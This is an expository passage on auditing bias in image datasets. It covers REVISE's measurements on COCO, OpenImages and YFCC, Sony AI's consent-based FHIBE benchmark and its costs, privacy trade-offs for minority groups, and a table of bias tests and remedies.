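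Its object measures cover how often each category appears, how large it is in the picture, and what surrounds it. In COCO, 77% of aeroplanes fall into the largest of five size classes, because few of the pictures show distant planes in the sky. REVISE suggests searches that should bring in smaller ones, such as "airplane and surfboard". The person measures use similar calculations to compare groups. One estimates whether a person is using an object or is merely near it:

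distance between their centres / √(area of the person × area of the object),

with both areas as shares of the whole picture. Dividing by size corrects for the fact that people and things far from the camera appear close together.

In OpenImages, men and women do not differ significantly in how often they appear with an organ (the musical instrument). But the distance measure differs between them, and the pictures show men playing the organ more often, while women are often just in the same room. Counting labels alone would have missed this. The measure is only a rough guide. In a check on six other kinds of object, it distinguished people using the object from those who were not with 67% to 88% accuracy, using cut-off points the researchers had chosen on the same examples.

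For geography, REVISE compares where pictures come from, what they show and who probably took them. YFCC has pictures from 196 countries, but for about 47% of these countries, visitors seem to have taken most of the pictures. Adding more pictures of one of these countries could correct its share of the dataset but still show it as tourists see it. REVISE also found that the tag "mosque" is 30 times as common for Iran as for other countries. This may be accurate, since Iran has many mosques, but the tool has no count of real mosques to compare with the tags.

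Wang and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which patterns are a problem. They point out that showing every object with equal numbers of men and women may not be the right aim.

The measurements can also be wrong. REVISE found that men in COCO take up 26.8% of the picture on average and women 13.8%. Meister and colleagues found the reverse, with 13% for men and 18% for women. Both studies inferred gender from COCO's captions, though they may have selected pictures or measured people differently. A dataset maker who trusted only one of them might adjust the dataset in the wrong direction.

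### FHIBE and the price of asking

Most audits rely on guesses by strangers or programs about the people in the pictures. Sony AI instead asked the people themselves for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in 2025. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader, describes FHIBE as the first publicly available, globally diverse, consent-based set of human images for testing bias in many vision tasks.

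FHIBE has more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). The people agreed to take part and received payment. According to Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper, FHIBE has more information supplied by the participants themselves than the 27 existing datasets it was compared with.

FHIBE also helps researchers separate dataset bias from social bias. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that the dataset includes information about the people, cameras and surroundings, including light and distance. If a program does worse on darker-skinned people, a researcher can check whether the difference remains among pictures taken in similar light. Gender Shades allowed only a rough version of this check, using portraits from one country.

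Asking people takes time and money. FHIBE took three years to make, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), and the *Nature* paper describes it as challenging and expensive to create. It is also small, with an average of about 25 participants per country or area. For a program that fails on 10% of people, a sample of 25 gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 25), or 6 percentage points, so FHIBE cannot measure error rates precisely for most countries.

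FHIBE is meant for testing, so a developer who finds a disparity with it needs other images to train a better program. Collecting those in the same way would be a much larger task. At about five images per person, a training set of a million images would require the consent of 200,000 people.

### When better coverage means more pictures of a group

Many of REVISE's suggested actions begin "Collect more images". For a small group, this advice puts accuracy and privacy in conflict. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a population, and a test dataset needs 1,000 people from the minority and 1,000 from everyone else. Each member of the minority is 19 times as likely as anyone else to be in the dataset. If the makers take the pictures from the web without asking, members of the minority face a much higher risk of losing privacy than other people do, just to get a service that works equally well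 for them.

Consent reduces this conflict but does not end it. People with good reason to distrust face recognition may refuse, and the program may keep working badly for them. Payment will persuade some, but it may put more pressure on poor people than on rich ones. Sony AI acknowledges that privacy, usefulness, diversity and feasibility compete. Dataset makers can decide how to balance them, but they must recognize that wider coverage has drawbacks for the people covered.

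Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, produced about 150,000 computer-generated pictures of some 15,000 invented people, balanced by age, race and gender much more closely than existing face datasets. But good coverage of a group still depended on how many of its members had already been photographed, because the researchers trained their generator on numerical descriptions of about 50,000 faces from existing datasets of real people. For combinations of age and race that were rare in those data, the generator produced too many similar faces, which the researchers had to filter out.

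### Tests and remedies for each problem

The last column of this table gives what would remain even if the remedy worked perfectly.

| Problem | Test | Remedy | What the remedy leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Compare the dataset's contents with statistics about the target world | Collect from sources that the dataset misses | Injustice in the world itself |
| Capture bias | Compare viewpoint, light and framing within each kind of subject | Photograph the same subjects in other ways | The choice of subjects |
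| Label bias | Relabel a sample using clear definitions | Correct mistakes and record real disagreement | Accurate labels that demean people |
| Negative set bias | Test with negatives from other sources | Add varied and difficult negatives | Faults in the positive examples |
| Allocative harm: a service works worse for one group | Measure errors separately for each group | Retrain with suitable pictures of that group | Harmful uses of an accurate service |
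| Representational harm: stereotyping | Compare how labels and outputs describe each group | Balance the association, then test the output again | Cues that nobody has labelled |
| Representational harm: demeaning categories | Read the list of categories and inspect their pictures | Delete the categories | Old copies, and models trained on them |
| Use of people's pictures without consent | Check how the makers obtained the pictures | Ask and pay people, or delete the pictures | Any mismatch with the target world |
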